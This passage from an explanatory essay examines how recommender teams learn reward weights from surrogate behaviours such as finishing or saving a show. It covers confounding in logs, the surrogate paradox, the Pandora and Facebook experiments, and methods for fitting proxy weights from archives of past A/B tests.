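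2. Surrogacy: $W \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid S,\,X,\,P=E$. For someone whose behaviour and characteristics are known, also knowing which version they had does not improve the prediction of whether they stay.
3. Comparability: $P \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid S,\,X$. The same behaviour goes with the same retention in the old data as in the new test.

The method also needs the two samples to overlap. If the new version leads people to behave in ways that don't appear in the old data, the index has no data on which to base a prediction.

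The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the surrogacy condition in 1989 for clinical trials, where researchers wanted to judge a cancer drug by an early measurement, such as tumour size, instead of waiting to see how long patients lived. Athey and colleagues added the separate observational sample, so they had to state the comparability condition that earlier writers had taken for granted.

The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training experiment in Riverside, California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues estimated 6.1 points using only the first six quarters of data from Riverside and an index fitted in three other parts of California. If they had assumed that the early effect would last, they would have estimated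 11.7 points.

Much of that success depended on the assumptions. When the researchers dropped the surrogacy assumption and kept the other two, the same six quarters of data were consistent with any effect between a loss of 18.6 points and a gain of 12.4. Dropping only comparability gave a range from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4. The short-term measures were also very close to the outcome, since they included employment itself, whereas finishing a show is much less closely related to deciding to renew.

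### Where a recommender breaks the assumptions

An A/B test satisfies unconfoundedness because it assigns versions at random. This assumption fails in ordinary logs because the recommender selected items for each person using predictions of what they would like. If people who saw a long drama stayed more often than those who didn't, that may be because the recommender showed it to viewers who were already committed. A team that learns the value of individual recommendations from these logs therefore violates unconfoundedness, whichever behaviour it uses as a proxy.

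Surrogacy is harder to satisfy because it has two requirements. The new version must affect retention only through the behaviours in $S$ (full mediation), and no unmeasured factor can influence both those behaviours and retention. A/B tests don't guarantee the second requirement, because they randomise which version users get but users still decide what to finish. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) includes a diagram of this situation, with a randomised treatment and a hidden cause of both the surrogate and the outcome.

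In the opening example, the hidden cause can make finishing a show fail Prentice's criterion. Suppose the service runs an A/B test with 1,000 users in each group, and the new version doubles the number of light users who finish a show from 100 to 200. The control group has 400 finishers, of whom 80 per cent stay. The treatment group has 500 finishers, and 74 per cent of all 500 stay. Among those who don't finish, 63.3 per cent stay in the control group and 66 per cent in the treatment group. The criterion fails because the version a user had helps to predict whether they stay, even when we know whether they finished. This happens even though the new version changed only who finished a show and had no effect on anyone's retention.

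This also makes the assumption hard to test. Athey and colleagues show that no test of the three assumptions is possible when the treatment and the long-term outcome are in separate samples. A company that has run a long experiment can fit a regression that predicts retention from behaviour and version, and check whether the version still matters. But Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, warn that this is not a valid test of full mediation when there is a hidden cause. In the example, the regression would find that the version matters, and an analyst might look for a missing behaviour that doesn't exist.

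Full mediation can fail because a recommendation affects people in ways the logs don't record, such as making them trust the service less. It can also fail because the policy stays in place after the short-term measurements end. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop where experts from online platforms discussed these methods, points out that a permanent change violates the classical assumption in this way. A user's behaviour in the first week can't mediate the effect of recommendations they will see in the tenth.

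Comparability fails when the new policy changes what a behaviour means. In the example, finishers in the old data were 16.7 points more likely to stay than other users. Under the new version the gap is 8 points, because more of the finishers are light users. Sigerson and colleagues report a more obvious case from one participant. A team finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. More people will open the app on day 7, but they will include people who would not have opened it without a reminder.

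The users may also differ. A short experiment includes a larger share of frequent visitors than of occasional ones, and misses anyone who doesn't visit while it runs. Occasional visitors are the people Google and Pinterest most wanted to keep.

### The surrogate paradox

It might seem enough to find behaviours that really do cause retention. Suppose a company has established, beyond any doubt, that each additional click raises a user's chance of staying by 2 percentage points. It then tries a policy that favours clickbait. The new policy produces one extra click per user, but the misleading titles also cost the service some trust, which lowers retention by 3 points. If $\Delta S$ is the change in clicks and $d$ is the effect that bypasses them, the change in retention is

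$$\Delta Y = 2\,\Delta S + d = 2 \times 1 - 3 = -1 .$$

The surrogate, which includes only the clicks, predicts a gain of 2 points. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves a surrogate that is positively linked to the outcome, but the outcome gets worse.

The mistake in this example is to assume that a click is worth the same however the policy gets it. There is no confounding, and the value of a click is correct. Another policy that used honest titles, produced half an extra click per user, and had no effect on trust would raise retention by 1 point. But a reward of 2 per click gives the clickbait policy a score of 2 and the honest one a score of 1, so training would select the clickbait policy even though it loses subscribers.

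Measuring more behaviours can help. Athey and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an analyst uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. If the past data come from informative advertisements, clicks will correlate with purchases, but the prediction will fail for a clickbait advertisement. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website should reduce the error, since people who were tricked into clicking tend to leave. For the same reason, a recommender might do better with clicks and viewing time than with clicks alone. But this works only if the loss of trust changes a measured behaviour before data collection ends.

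The paradox can also occur when all the effect goes through the measured behaviour. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that greatly increases engagement among people who were unlikely to unsubscribe, and slightly decreases it among people who were close to leaving. With invented numbers, suppose 800 loyal users each watch two more hours a week, which doesn't affect whether they stay. Another 200, who were close to leaving, each watch one hour less, which makes each of them 5 points more likely to leave. Average viewing rises by 1.4 hours a week, but the service loses ten more subscribers. A single weight for an hour of viewing can't represent this, because the effect of an hour on retention differs between users.

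Something like the clickbait case seems to have happened at Facebook. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook randomly chose a group of users and removed some of the quality signals from the formula that ranked posts for them. The largest effects came from disabling the signals that identified clickbait and pages built mainly to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active overall than other users. The reverse happened when YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above a comparison group's.

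Most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, and that published work overstates how common they are because reversals make interesting papers. They may well be right about product changes in general, but the exceptions they named included changes to signals of content quality. A recommender's reward is largely a judgement about which content is good, so a low rate of reversals across all product changes, including those to buttons and menus, offers little reassurance about recommenders.

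### Controls, strata and stable rankings

The usual remedy for confounding is to compare similar users. In the opening example, this works fully if the service knows who the heavy users are. Among heavy users, 90 per cent stay whether or not they finish, and among light users 50 per cent do, so finishing no longer appears to improve retention.

A service rarely measures the confounder itself. It records how much people watched last month, which is only a rough guide to how much free time they have or how much they like the service. Suppose the service's label of heavy or light is right for 80 per cent of users in each group. Of the 500 people it labels heavy, 400 are labelled correctly. Among those 500, 86.9 per cent of finishers stay, compared with 76.7 per cent of the others. Among the people labelled light, the figures are 67.1 and 54.4 per cent. The average gap is about 11.5 points, down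 from 16.7. This fairly accurate control removes less than a third of the bias, and the engineer cannot tell from the logs how much is left.

Wang and colleagues at Google checked whether a behaviour stays important across groups of users. A confounded behaviour can pass this check, and it can pass a resampling test just as easily. If an analyst drew many random samples of 1,000 users from a population like the one in the example, finishers would stay more in almost every sample, with a gap between about 11 and 22 points in 95 per cent of them. With a million users per sample, the gap would hardly vary. Every sample would contain heavy users, who finish more and stay more, so the stability would only show that the correlation is real.

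If finishing became more common for a reason unrelated to the users, and retention then rose by the amount the weight predicts, that would be evidence that finishing causes retention. An experiment can create such a change, which resampling the same logs cannot do.

Adding more behaviours to the index makes full mediation more plausible, but it does not by itself remove a hidden cause. According to the 2024 paper on confounding-robust indices, behaviours can carry all of a treatment's effect and still fail Prentice's criterion, and uncorrected confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects. One would expect overestimates if the people who engage more would have stayed anyway.

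Some newer methods assume that surrogacy fails. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) attempts to estimate long-term effects despite unobserved confounding. Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, show how the estimate depends on how badly surrogacy fails. They suppose that the treatment and the long-term outcome remain related even among people with the same behaviour and characteristics. If the analyst specifies that relationship, a reweighted version of the index gives the correct effect, provided comparability holds. The analyst can't learn the relationship from the two separate samples, but can try a range of plausible ones and see whether the conclusion still holds. For a reward, this would at least show which weights depend on an optimistic assumption.

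### What Pandora's logs got wrong

Invented examples can show that confounding is possible, but measuring how large it is in practice requires estimating the same effect from both logs and an experiment. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this at Pandora, an internet radio service, in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. The experiment ran for 21 months from June 2014 and included almost 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly assigned nine groups, each containing 1 per cent of its listeners, to different amounts of advertising, and kept a further 10 per cent on its normal schedule. The nine groups had three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two advertisements per break.

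Goli and colleagues then tried to estimate the effect as if the experiment had never taken place. They used the 18 million listeners on the normal schedule, whose advertising still varied because advertisers cared more about reaching some people than others. They first used a simple regression, then controlled for each listener's age, postal code, and listening and advertising before the experiment. They also tried instrumental variables, a method that uses only the part of the variation that comes from an outside source. For that source, they chose the differences in average advertising between age groups and regions, which reflect what advertisers want.

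The table gives the estimated effect of one additional advertisement per hour. The normal schedule worked out at about 3.6 per hour.

| Method | Hours listened | Days active | Holding a paid subscription | Leaving Pandora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% | +0.145 points | +0.34 points |
| Logs, simple regression | −3.5% | −1.1% | −0.097 points | +1.41 points |
| Logs, with controls | −6.3% | −4.2% | −0.145 points | +2.39 points |
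| Logs, instrumental variables | −11.5% | −8.9% | not reported | not reported |

The logs gave the right sign for listening and for leaving, but the sizes were badly wrong. For hours listened, the estimates were between 1.7 and 5.5 times the experimental one. The more sophisticated methods did worse than the simple regression. (The paper's text says that adding controls reduced the bias for leaving, but the figures in its own table show the bias increasing.)

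In the experiment, more advertising led more people to pay for the ad-free subscription, but in the logs, people who heard more advertising were less likely to pay. Goli and colleagues point out that an analyst could easily have explained the pattern in the logs by supposing that advertising spoils the free service and stops people forming the habit that would lead them to subscribe. Adding controls would only have made the analyst more confident in this plausible but wrong explanation.

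The researchers also compared each listener with the same listener 20 months earlier, which removes any fixed difference between people. For days active, this gave a fall of 2.4 per cent, close to the experiment's 2.1 per cent for a comparable group. For hours, it gave a fall of 6.6 per cent, where the experiment gave 2.3. This is probably because advertisers limit how often one person can hear the same advertisement. People who listen for many hours use up the advertisements available to them and then hear fewer per hour, so heavy listening causes light advertising as well as the reverse.

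How much someone watches affects what a recommender shows them. Someone who watches a lot will run out of obvious recommendations and see stranger ones, so strange recommendations might correlate with retention in the logs even if nobody likes them.

The comparison is limited as evidence about learned rewards, because Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of advertising, which the company controls, and did not test a surrogate index or any behaviour such as finishing a song. But estimating the value of a behaviour from logs is probably harder, because users choose their own behaviour for reasons closely connected with whether they will stay. Full mediation is also doubtful for a permanent change, because the effect of the extra advertising on listening in the experiment kept growing for a year or more, and was about three times larger at the end than in the first month.

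### The case for a biased surrogate

Companies use observational surrogates anyway, and have a reasonable defence. The one-day workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They spent eight hours discussing and revising propositions that the organisers had drafted from published evidence and their own experience. The revised propositions record what experienced practitioners believe, which is weaker evidence than an experiment but includes knowledge that companies seldom publish.

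The participants broadly agreed that confounding will bias surrogates learned from logs. Those from media platforms doubted anyone could ever eliminate confounding from the link between short-term and long-term engagement.

Even so, two organisations that built such surrogates reported that these worked well for making decisions. In A/B tests, effects on the surrogate were highly correlated with effects on the long-term outcome, and both would usually have led to the same launch decision. A biased surrogate can easily produce these results. If confounding makes every effect look three times its real size, a company that launches whatever has a positive effect will still make the right choice every time.

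Speed also matters, because a company that waited for certainty about each change would test far fewer ideas. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), based on 200 A/B tests at Netflix, argues that a company can gain more from running many short tests than it loses by measuring long-term effects less reliably.

The workshop attached caveats to this defence. A surrogate can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong, and companies often need the size to weigh a change against its costs. Few companies have run many long experiments, so their checks on a surrogate often have too little statistical power to detect even a serious failure.

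Surrogates can also make the results look more certain than they are. Actual retention varies more between users than the index in the opening example, because each user either stays or leaves, while the index gives every finisher 0.8 and everyone else 0.633. If an analyst used the index in an A/B test and treated these values as exact, the confidence interval would be less than a fifth as wide as the interval for actual retention. It would lie around a gain of 1.7 points, although the real effect was zero. A larger test would make the interval narrower without moving it closer to zero, because the interval reflects only the noise in the sample. Participants noted that this problem is worst when the short-term measures explain little of the long-term outcome, as is usual for retention.

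They agreed that a company should learn its surrogates from experiments whenever it has enough of them, and rely on logs when it doesn't.

### Why a reward needs more than a launch decision

The defence of biased surrogates applies to launch decisions and is much weaker for rewards. A surrogate only needs to predict the sign of the effect correctly for the changes that people propose to be useful for launch decisions. But a policy uses the reward to choose between thousands of items, so the relative sizes of the reward's weights matter too.

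Suppose that in the logs, finishing a show is associated with 16.7 points of retention and saving one with 5. Saving does raise retention by 5 points, but finishing has no effect. Suppose also that every product change the company has tested either increased both behaviours or decreased both. The surrogate will have predicted the sign of the retention change correctly each time, so it would have a perfect record in a review of past launches.

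Suppose a policy has to choose between two titles. For every thousand people who see title A, 30 finish it and 10 save it. For title B, 10 finish it and 30 save it. The learned reward is about 5.5 extra subscribers per thousand viewers for A and 3.2 for B, so the policy shows A. The true values are 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. The company would lose two-thirds of the available benefit, even though the learned reward had never given the wrong result for a launch.

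Training also moves the policy away from the conditions in which the surrogate predicted retention well. Past tests changed finishing and saving together because their designers were trying to improve the service. A trained policy might get more finishes just by favouring short shows, and those finishes may be very different from the ones in the logs.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the *Boston Globe*, where Yang and colleagues used a surrogate index to train a policy for choosing which digital subscribers should get a discount. In the first experiment, about 1,000 of some 45,000 subscribers paid $4.99 a week for eight weeks instead of $6.93. The researchers used revenue and reading over the following months to predict long-term revenue, and trained the policy on that prediction. Once they had 18 months of actual revenue, they trained a second policy on it for comparison.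 The later version of *Targeting for long-term outcomes* reports that the two policies were statistically indistinguishable, while policies trained directly on one to six months' revenue did not detectably improve on what the newspaper was already doing. Yang and colleagues projected a gain of $4–5 million over three years from two experiments.

They also prove that choosing a policy requires slightly weaker assumptions than estimating an effect. The policy only has to pick the better option for each subscriber, so an error that leaves the order of the options unchanged doesn't affect the choice. The same is true of a recommender, but an error in the weights can easily change the order, as the two titles show.

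The newspaper's problem was also much easier. Its policy chose from a handful of offers once per campaign, and the researchers had assigned the discounts at random. The short-term measures included several months of revenue, which is part of the long-term revenue they were trying to predict, and a policy that only chooses discounts has few ways to raise early revenue without raising the total. Sigerson and colleagues add that the comparison between the two policies had low statistical power, so it could have missed a substantial difference.

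## Learning the weights from past experiments

A company can learn the weights from its past A/B tests by comparing tests instead of users. Each test is one data point, made up of the treatment effects on finishing a show, saving a show and retention. If the product changes that increased finishing also tended to increase retention, finishing gets a large weight.

Random assignment removes most of the confounding that biases weights learned from logs. In the last section's invented service, finishing a show appeared to raise retention by 16.7 points but had no effect. If a new version of that service raised the share of users who finish a show by 10 points, retention would not change, and an analyst would record the pair (+10, 0). A few dozen such pairs would show that finishing a show doesn't affect retention.

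In exchange, *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the true effects in every test, past and future, are independent draws from one distribution. The effect on retention does not have to pass entirely through the measured behaviours. If some past changes raised clicks with misleading titles and lost subscribers, those tests reduce the weight on clicks. But the weight is an average over the kinds of change the company tried, so it will predict the next test well only if the company keeps trying a similar mix. Tripuraneni and colleagues call the assumption strong and unsuitable for some applications, though they found no significant evidence against it in their own archive of tests.

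### The best proxy depends on the size of the test

That archive contained 307 A/B tests of a recommender, from a team at Google. Companies often call their main long-term metric the north star, so the researchers write $\Delta^N$ for a change's true effect on it. $\Delta^P$ is the true effect on a proxy metric, and $\hat\Delta^P$ is the effect that the test measures, which includes noise. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between what a team sees and what it wants to know:

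$$\operatorname{corr}(\Delta^N,\hat\Delta^P)=\frac{\operatorname{corr}(\Delta^N,\Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1+\Xi/\operatorname{Var}(\Delta^P)}} .$$

The numerator is the latent correlation, which measures how closely the true effects agree. $\Xi$ is the variance of the noise in one test, and $\operatorname{Var}(\Delta^P)$ is the variance of the true effect on the proxy across tests. The ratio $\Xi / \operatorname{Var}(\Delta^P)$ is inversely proportional to the number of users.

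Suppose proxy A has a latent correlation of 0.9 and proxy B has 0.5, and their noise ratios in a small test are 8 and 0.25. Their qualities are $0.9/\sqrt{9}=0.30$ and $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}=0.45$, so the team should use B. In a test with 100 times as many users, the noise ratios fall to 0.08 and 0.0025 and the qualities become 0.87 and 0.50, which makes A much better. If the effects follow bell curves centred on zero, quality also determines how often the measured proxy and the true long-term effect have the same sign. In the small test, the signs match 60 per cent of the time for A and 65 per cent for B. In the large test, they match 83 per cent of the time for A and 67 per cent for B.

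Real metrics show this trade-off. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 tests of a large recommender. The metrics that most often showed a significant change tended to agree less with the long-term north star. The autosurrogate, which is the short-run value of the north star itself, agreed best but was the least sensitive. Zito and colleagues searched for weighted combinations of metrics that no other combination beats on both sensitivity and agreement. Some of these were eight times as sensitive as the north star.

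Tripuraneni and colleagues combine proxies by choosing the weights $\mathbf{w}$, none negative and all adding up to 1, that maximise the quality of the total. Leaving out a constant, they maximise

$$\frac{\mathbf{w}^\top \operatorname{Cov}(\Delta^N,\mathbf{\Delta}^P)}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^\top\left(\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{\Delta}^P)+\mathbf{\Xi}\right)\mathbf{w}}} .$$

Investors solve the same problem when they choose the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return divided by the volatility. Each proxy corresponds to an asset whose expected return is the proxy's covariance with the long-term effect. Two proxies that move together are like shares in two similar companies, so it makes little sense to give both a large weight.

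If the true effects of A and B have equal variance and a correlation of 0.45, and their noise is independent, the best combination for the small test is 18 per cent A and 82 per cent B. Its quality is 0.51, better than either metric alone. For the large test, the best combination is 83 per cent A and 17 per cent B, with a quality of 0.88.

All of this requires the covariances of the true effects, which nobody observes. The researchers estimate them with a hierarchical model. In the upper layer, the true effects come from a bell-shaped distribution with unknown covariance $\Lambda$. In the lower layer, test $i$ adds noise with covariance $\Xi_i$, which the analyst can calculate from the variation between users. The measured effects should therefore have covariance $\Lambda+\Xi_i$, and the researchers use software to fit $\Lambda$ to the past experiments. The noise at Google depended mainly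 on the number of users, so the team could set the weights before a test began.

The researchers started from three proxies that their colleagues considered relevant to long-term satisfaction. They fitted the weights on three-quarters of the tests and evaluated them on the remaining quarter, holding out each quarter in turn. The table also includes a composite from an earlier method, which uses the same weights for every test. Sensitivity is the share of tests in which a metric changed significantly. To calculate the proxy score, the researchers took the tests in which both the metric and the north star changed significantly, and subtracted the number where they moved in opposite directions from the number where they moved in the same direction. They then divided the result by the number of tests in which the north star changed significantly.

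| Metric | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite adjusted to test size | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Composite with fixed weights | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Proxy 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Proxy 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Proxy 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Both composites are about three times as sensitive as proxy 1 and agree with the north star at least as well. Adjusting the weights to the size of the test adds a smaller improvement. A single test still reveals little about the long term. Under the model, a quality of 0.302 means that the composite has the same sign as the true long-term effect in only about 60 per cent of tests. Many of those effects are probably tiny, and a team that launches only on a significant result will get the sign right more often.

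A related method includes the north star in the combination. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studied 15 tests at Netflix with a total of 50 new versions. The north star was plays, and the proxy was clicks. About 60 per cent of the versions changed clicks significantly, compared with 25 per cent for plays. With fewer than about 2 million users in each group, the best blend was all clicks. At 5 million, the median size, it was 52 per cent clicks, and at 25 million about 10 per cent. Chou's simulations also show that a team shouldn't rely on a proxy alone in very large tests, because false positives become more common as the number of users grows. If a change affects the proxy but not the north star, a larger test is more likely to detect the effect on the proxy.

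### How confounding gets back in

The hierarchical model is necessary because the obvious method has a flaw. That method regresses the measured changes in retention on the measured changes in behaviour across many tests.

In a placebo test, both groups get the same version. Random assignment never divides users perfectly, so the treated group will have slightly more heavy users in some tests and slightly fewer in others. In the invented service, heavy users finish more shows and are more likely to stay, so the measured effects on finishing and retention will tend to be both positive or both negative. Across hundreds of placebo tests, these measured effects will fall along a line, although no test had any real effect. Statisticians call this correlated measurement error. The line's slope will be 16.7 points of retention per finished show, the same as in the confounded logs, because the same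 differences between users produce both. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a company can check for this in its own archive by randomly reshuffling which users count as treated.

In real tests, the regression gives a mixture of the true slope and the one from the logs. Let $\beta$ be the true slope, $b$ the slope among users, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the true effects on the behaviour and $\omega^2$ the variance of the noise. With many tests of equal size, the regression gives

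$$\frac{\sigma^2\beta+\omega^2 b}{\sigma^2+\omega^2}.$$

With a million users in each group, the noise in the effect on finishing has a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. If the true effects of product changes are about that large, the regression will estimate the value of a finished show at 8.3 points, half the error in the estimate from the logs. Adding more tests of the same size makes the regression's estimate more precise but no less biased. With ten million users in each group, the estimate falls to 1.5 points.

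Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated tests in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the effects. The measured effects then have a correlation of 0.53, so a poor proxy looks like a fairly good one. In Google's archive, the noise in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the north star. Zito and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the north star makes it hard to distinguish correlated effects from correlated noise, which is a reason for caution about how well their sensitive proxies agree with the north star.

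### Removing the correlated noise

One remedy is to split each test's users at random into two halves and estimate the effects separately in each. Coey and Cunningham (2019), in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, developed this approach at Facebook. An analyst compares the effect on finishing in one half with the effect on retention in the other. The product change is the same in both halves, but they contain different people, so an excess of heavy users in one treatment group says nothing about the other. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the effects on finishing in the two halves, and $y_2$ is the effect on retention in the second half, the slope is

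$$\hat\beta=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,y_2)}{\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,x_2)}.$$

The denominator also has to combine the halves, because noise would inflate the ordinary variance of $x_1$ and make the slope too small. Splitting the users makes each estimate noisier, since each uses only half of them.

Another approach keeps all the users together and subtracts the noise. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, adapted methods for this from research on weak instruments. Random assignment is an ideal instrumental variable, since it has nothing to do with how much free time people have. The instrument is weak if it changes behaviour only a little compared with the noise, as most product changes do. Their total-covariance estimator is

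$$\hat\beta=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat x,\hat y)-\Omega_{xy}}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat x)-\Omega_{xx}},$$

where $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ are the measured effects and the $\Omega$ terms are the covariance and variance that noise alone would produce. Companies can estimate these terms very precisely because they have data on millions of users. Bibaut and colleagues also use a jackknife, a technique that leaves each observation out of the calculation used to predict it, so that its own noise can't appear on both sides of the regression. They show that estimates of the covariance of the true effects can approach the right answer as the number of tests grows, even if every individual test stays weak. A company can therefore learn from an archive of small tests if it corrects for the noise.

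These methods produce linear relationships. Netflix (2024) considers that an advantage, because many independent teams there run thousands of tests a year and need weights they can interpret. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* extends the jackknife to nonlinear relationships, so an extra hour of viewing could matter more for some people than for others.

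Google's hierarchical model is a third way to separate effects from noise. It is a form of empirical Bayes, a family of techniques that use the whole archive of experiments to estimate how large true effects tend to be. Sigerson and colleagues report that Day, Dalton and others at Meta use past experiments as instruments to build a regularised model that predicts the long-run effects of new experiments. Regularisation penalises complicated or extreme weights, which helps when there are many candidate behaviours and few tests.

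A simpler option is to fit the weights only on the tests with the strongest effects, where noise matters least. *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* (2017) describes an early method that can do this automatically. Sigerson and colleagues warn that this approach estimates the relationship from outliers, so the result may not apply to ordinary changes.

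Some archives of past experiments don't need a correction. When Chou split the Netflix tests in two, the slope between clicks and plays was close to the uncorrected slope, probably because the true effects on clicks were large compared with the noise.

### When a correction makes the choice worse

*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) argues that removing the correlated noise can lead a company to choose a worse proxy. In the paper's example, the true effects of candidate A have a covariance of 1.0 with the north star, and those of candidate B have 0.8, so A is better. The noise adds 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's. Without a correction, the company sees 2.0 and 1.2, which puts A ahead by 0.8. A perfect correction reduces that lead to 0.2.

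Subtracting the noise term removes a bias that happened to favour the better candidate, but it does not make the company's covariance estimates, which come from a limited number of tests, any more precise. To identify the better candidate as reliably as before, the company would need estimates four times as precise, which would take sixteen times as many tests.

Whether the bias favours the right candidate depends on the archive. Provenzano examined 262 tests and 69 candidate proxies at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. The north star was profit during the test and the following four weeks. Provenzano used split tests to measure how well each candidate's effects agreed with the north star's. Candidates with more strongly correlated noise tended to agree better, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

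In a simulation based on this archive, an uncorrected correlation ordered a random pair of candidates correctly 81.7 per cent of the time. Correcting only for the noise in the proxy raised this to 85.4 per cent, but removing the shared noise completely lowered it to between 64 and 73 per cent, depending on the method. When the simulation had no shared noise, the uncorrected method fell to 60.2 per cent and did worse than nearly all the corrections. Held-out tests from the real archive ranked the methods in almost the same order as the main simulation, although none of the individual differences was statistically significant.

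Zalando's north star metric, profit, is an extreme case because only about 10 per cent of the variation in measured effects on it came from true effects. The share was over 97 per cent in the simulations that Bibaut and colleagues used to check their estimator. Retention is probably closer to Zalando's profit than to those simulations, so Provenzano's result is a serious warning for anyone choosing among many candidate proxies with a few hundred tests.

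The shared noise is less helpful for setting a reward. A reward needs the relative sizes of the weights, which Provenzano's ranking measure does not capture. The information in the shared noise is also just the confounded correlation between users. It will mislead most when users who show more of a behaviour are also more likely to stay, but product changes raise one at the expense of the other, as clickbait raises clicks and lowers retention. A training algorithm searches for exactly those trade-offs, so the correction probably matters more for a reward than for a shortlist.

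### Which past tests count

The assumption that all tests come from one distribution is most plausible when the tests involve similar changes. Weights that work for changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking, and Sigerson and colleagues report that even among notification tests, old ones can become a poor guide to new ones.

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, relax the assumption by choosing the most relevant past tests for each new one. They worked with 196 tests from DoorDash, a food delivery company. Their method predicts a change's effect on day 55 from its daily effects on the same metric between days 6 and 19. It fits a regression only to the metrics from past tests whose early effects followed the most similar course, usually about the closest quarter. They trained it on the earliest 50 to 140 tests and predicted the next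 50, as a company would in practice. Its errors were substantially smaller than those of methods that predict each group's average outcome and then subtract one from the other.

The method needs only the average effects from each test, so it runs in minutes, while analysing individual users could take days. But the theory behind it assumes that each test is large enough to make noise negligible. If a test is too small, a chance excess of heavy users in the treatment group will raise the measured effect on both day 10 and day 55, and the method will appear to have predicted an effect that never existed. Matching also compares the shapes of past effects without considering their causes, so a change that increases early visits with reminders could match one that increased them with better recommendations.

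Even a careful method needs long tests, which are scarce. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, but most last two weeks or less. Learning weights from experiments alone takes at least as many long tests as there are behaviours to weigh, and usually far more. Google used 307 tests to fit weights for three proxies. Pinterest had about a thousand candidate behaviours when it searched its logs, so it would have needed at least a thousand long tests to weigh them all without some further restriction.

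The number of tests in an archive also overstates how much information it contains, because a few tests with unusually large effects can dominate a regression. For the typical candidate at Zalando, the 262 tests were equivalent to about ten equally informative ones.

Companies also don't choose long tests at random. They usually end an ordinary test early if the effect is very large in either direction, especially if it is obviously harmful. They reserve long holdouts, in which a group of users stays on an older version for months, for changes they consider important. The archive therefore has little evidence about large effects, and less about harmful changes than about good ones. This shortage of harmful changes is a particular problem for learning a reward, because the changes that a company stopped early may include the best examples of behaviour that a policy shouldn't pursue. Many long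 tests also accumulate new features as they run, so it is hard to tell which feature caused the final effect.

### From metric weights to reward weights

These methods produce weights for judging A/B tests. Turning them into a reward takes another step, which the papers don't supply.

For some metrics, the arithmetic is simple. Let $m_{jt}$ be the number of times behaviour $j$ follows recommendation $t$, and suppose that a user's total for that behaviour, $M_j$, is the sum over all their recommendations. If each recommendation earns a reward of $r_t=\sum_j w_j m_{jt}$, then

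$$\sum_t r_t=\sum_j w_j M_j ,$$

so a policy that maximises the total reward also maximises the composite metric.

Many metrics are not sums over individual recommendations. A user who enjoys three recommendations on Monday has been active for one day, and there is no rule for dividing that day among them. The share of plays that users complete can rise because people start fewer shows. A team could use only counts, but it might lose its best proxies.

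Counts have a subtler problem, because a user's total includes things they would have done without the recommendation. Suppose 30 of every 100 people who see title A finish it, but 28 of them would have found it through search and finished it anyway. Of every 100 who see title B, 12 finish it, and none of them would have watched anything otherwise. A reward for finishing gives A 30 points and B 12, but recommending A adds only 2 finished shows to the total, while recommending B adds 12. An A/B test measures this increase in the total, and the weight applies to it. The reward would therefore have to be based on an estimate of what each recommendation added, which is a separate causal problem.

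The effects must also add up over time. For example, the first show someone finishes in a month might raise their chance of renewing by 4 points, while later ones make no difference. If half the extra finishes in past tests were first ones, the estimated weight on finishing will be 2 points. That average works for new tests that resemble the old ones. But a policy trained on this weight will increase finishes where that is easiest, most likely among people who already finish several shows a month. Its reward could then rise substantially without any improvement in retention.

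The weights also depend on how the past experiments changed behaviour. An archive might contain many tests of the video player, in which faster loading led people to finish more shows and also made the whole service more pleasant. The weight on finishing would then include the value of faster loading. A recommender can't make videos load faster, so the extra finishes it produces would be worth less than that weight implies. Sigerson and colleagues suggest treating a surrogate as part of a causal mechanism and comparing only experiments that affect the same mechanism. For a reward, the most relevant tests would be those that changed only the recommendations, especially those that compared policies trained on different rewards. Netflix's reward engineering produces such a test at the end of each cycle. A team that completed two cycles a month would have 24 tests after a year and would still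 have to wait for the retention results.

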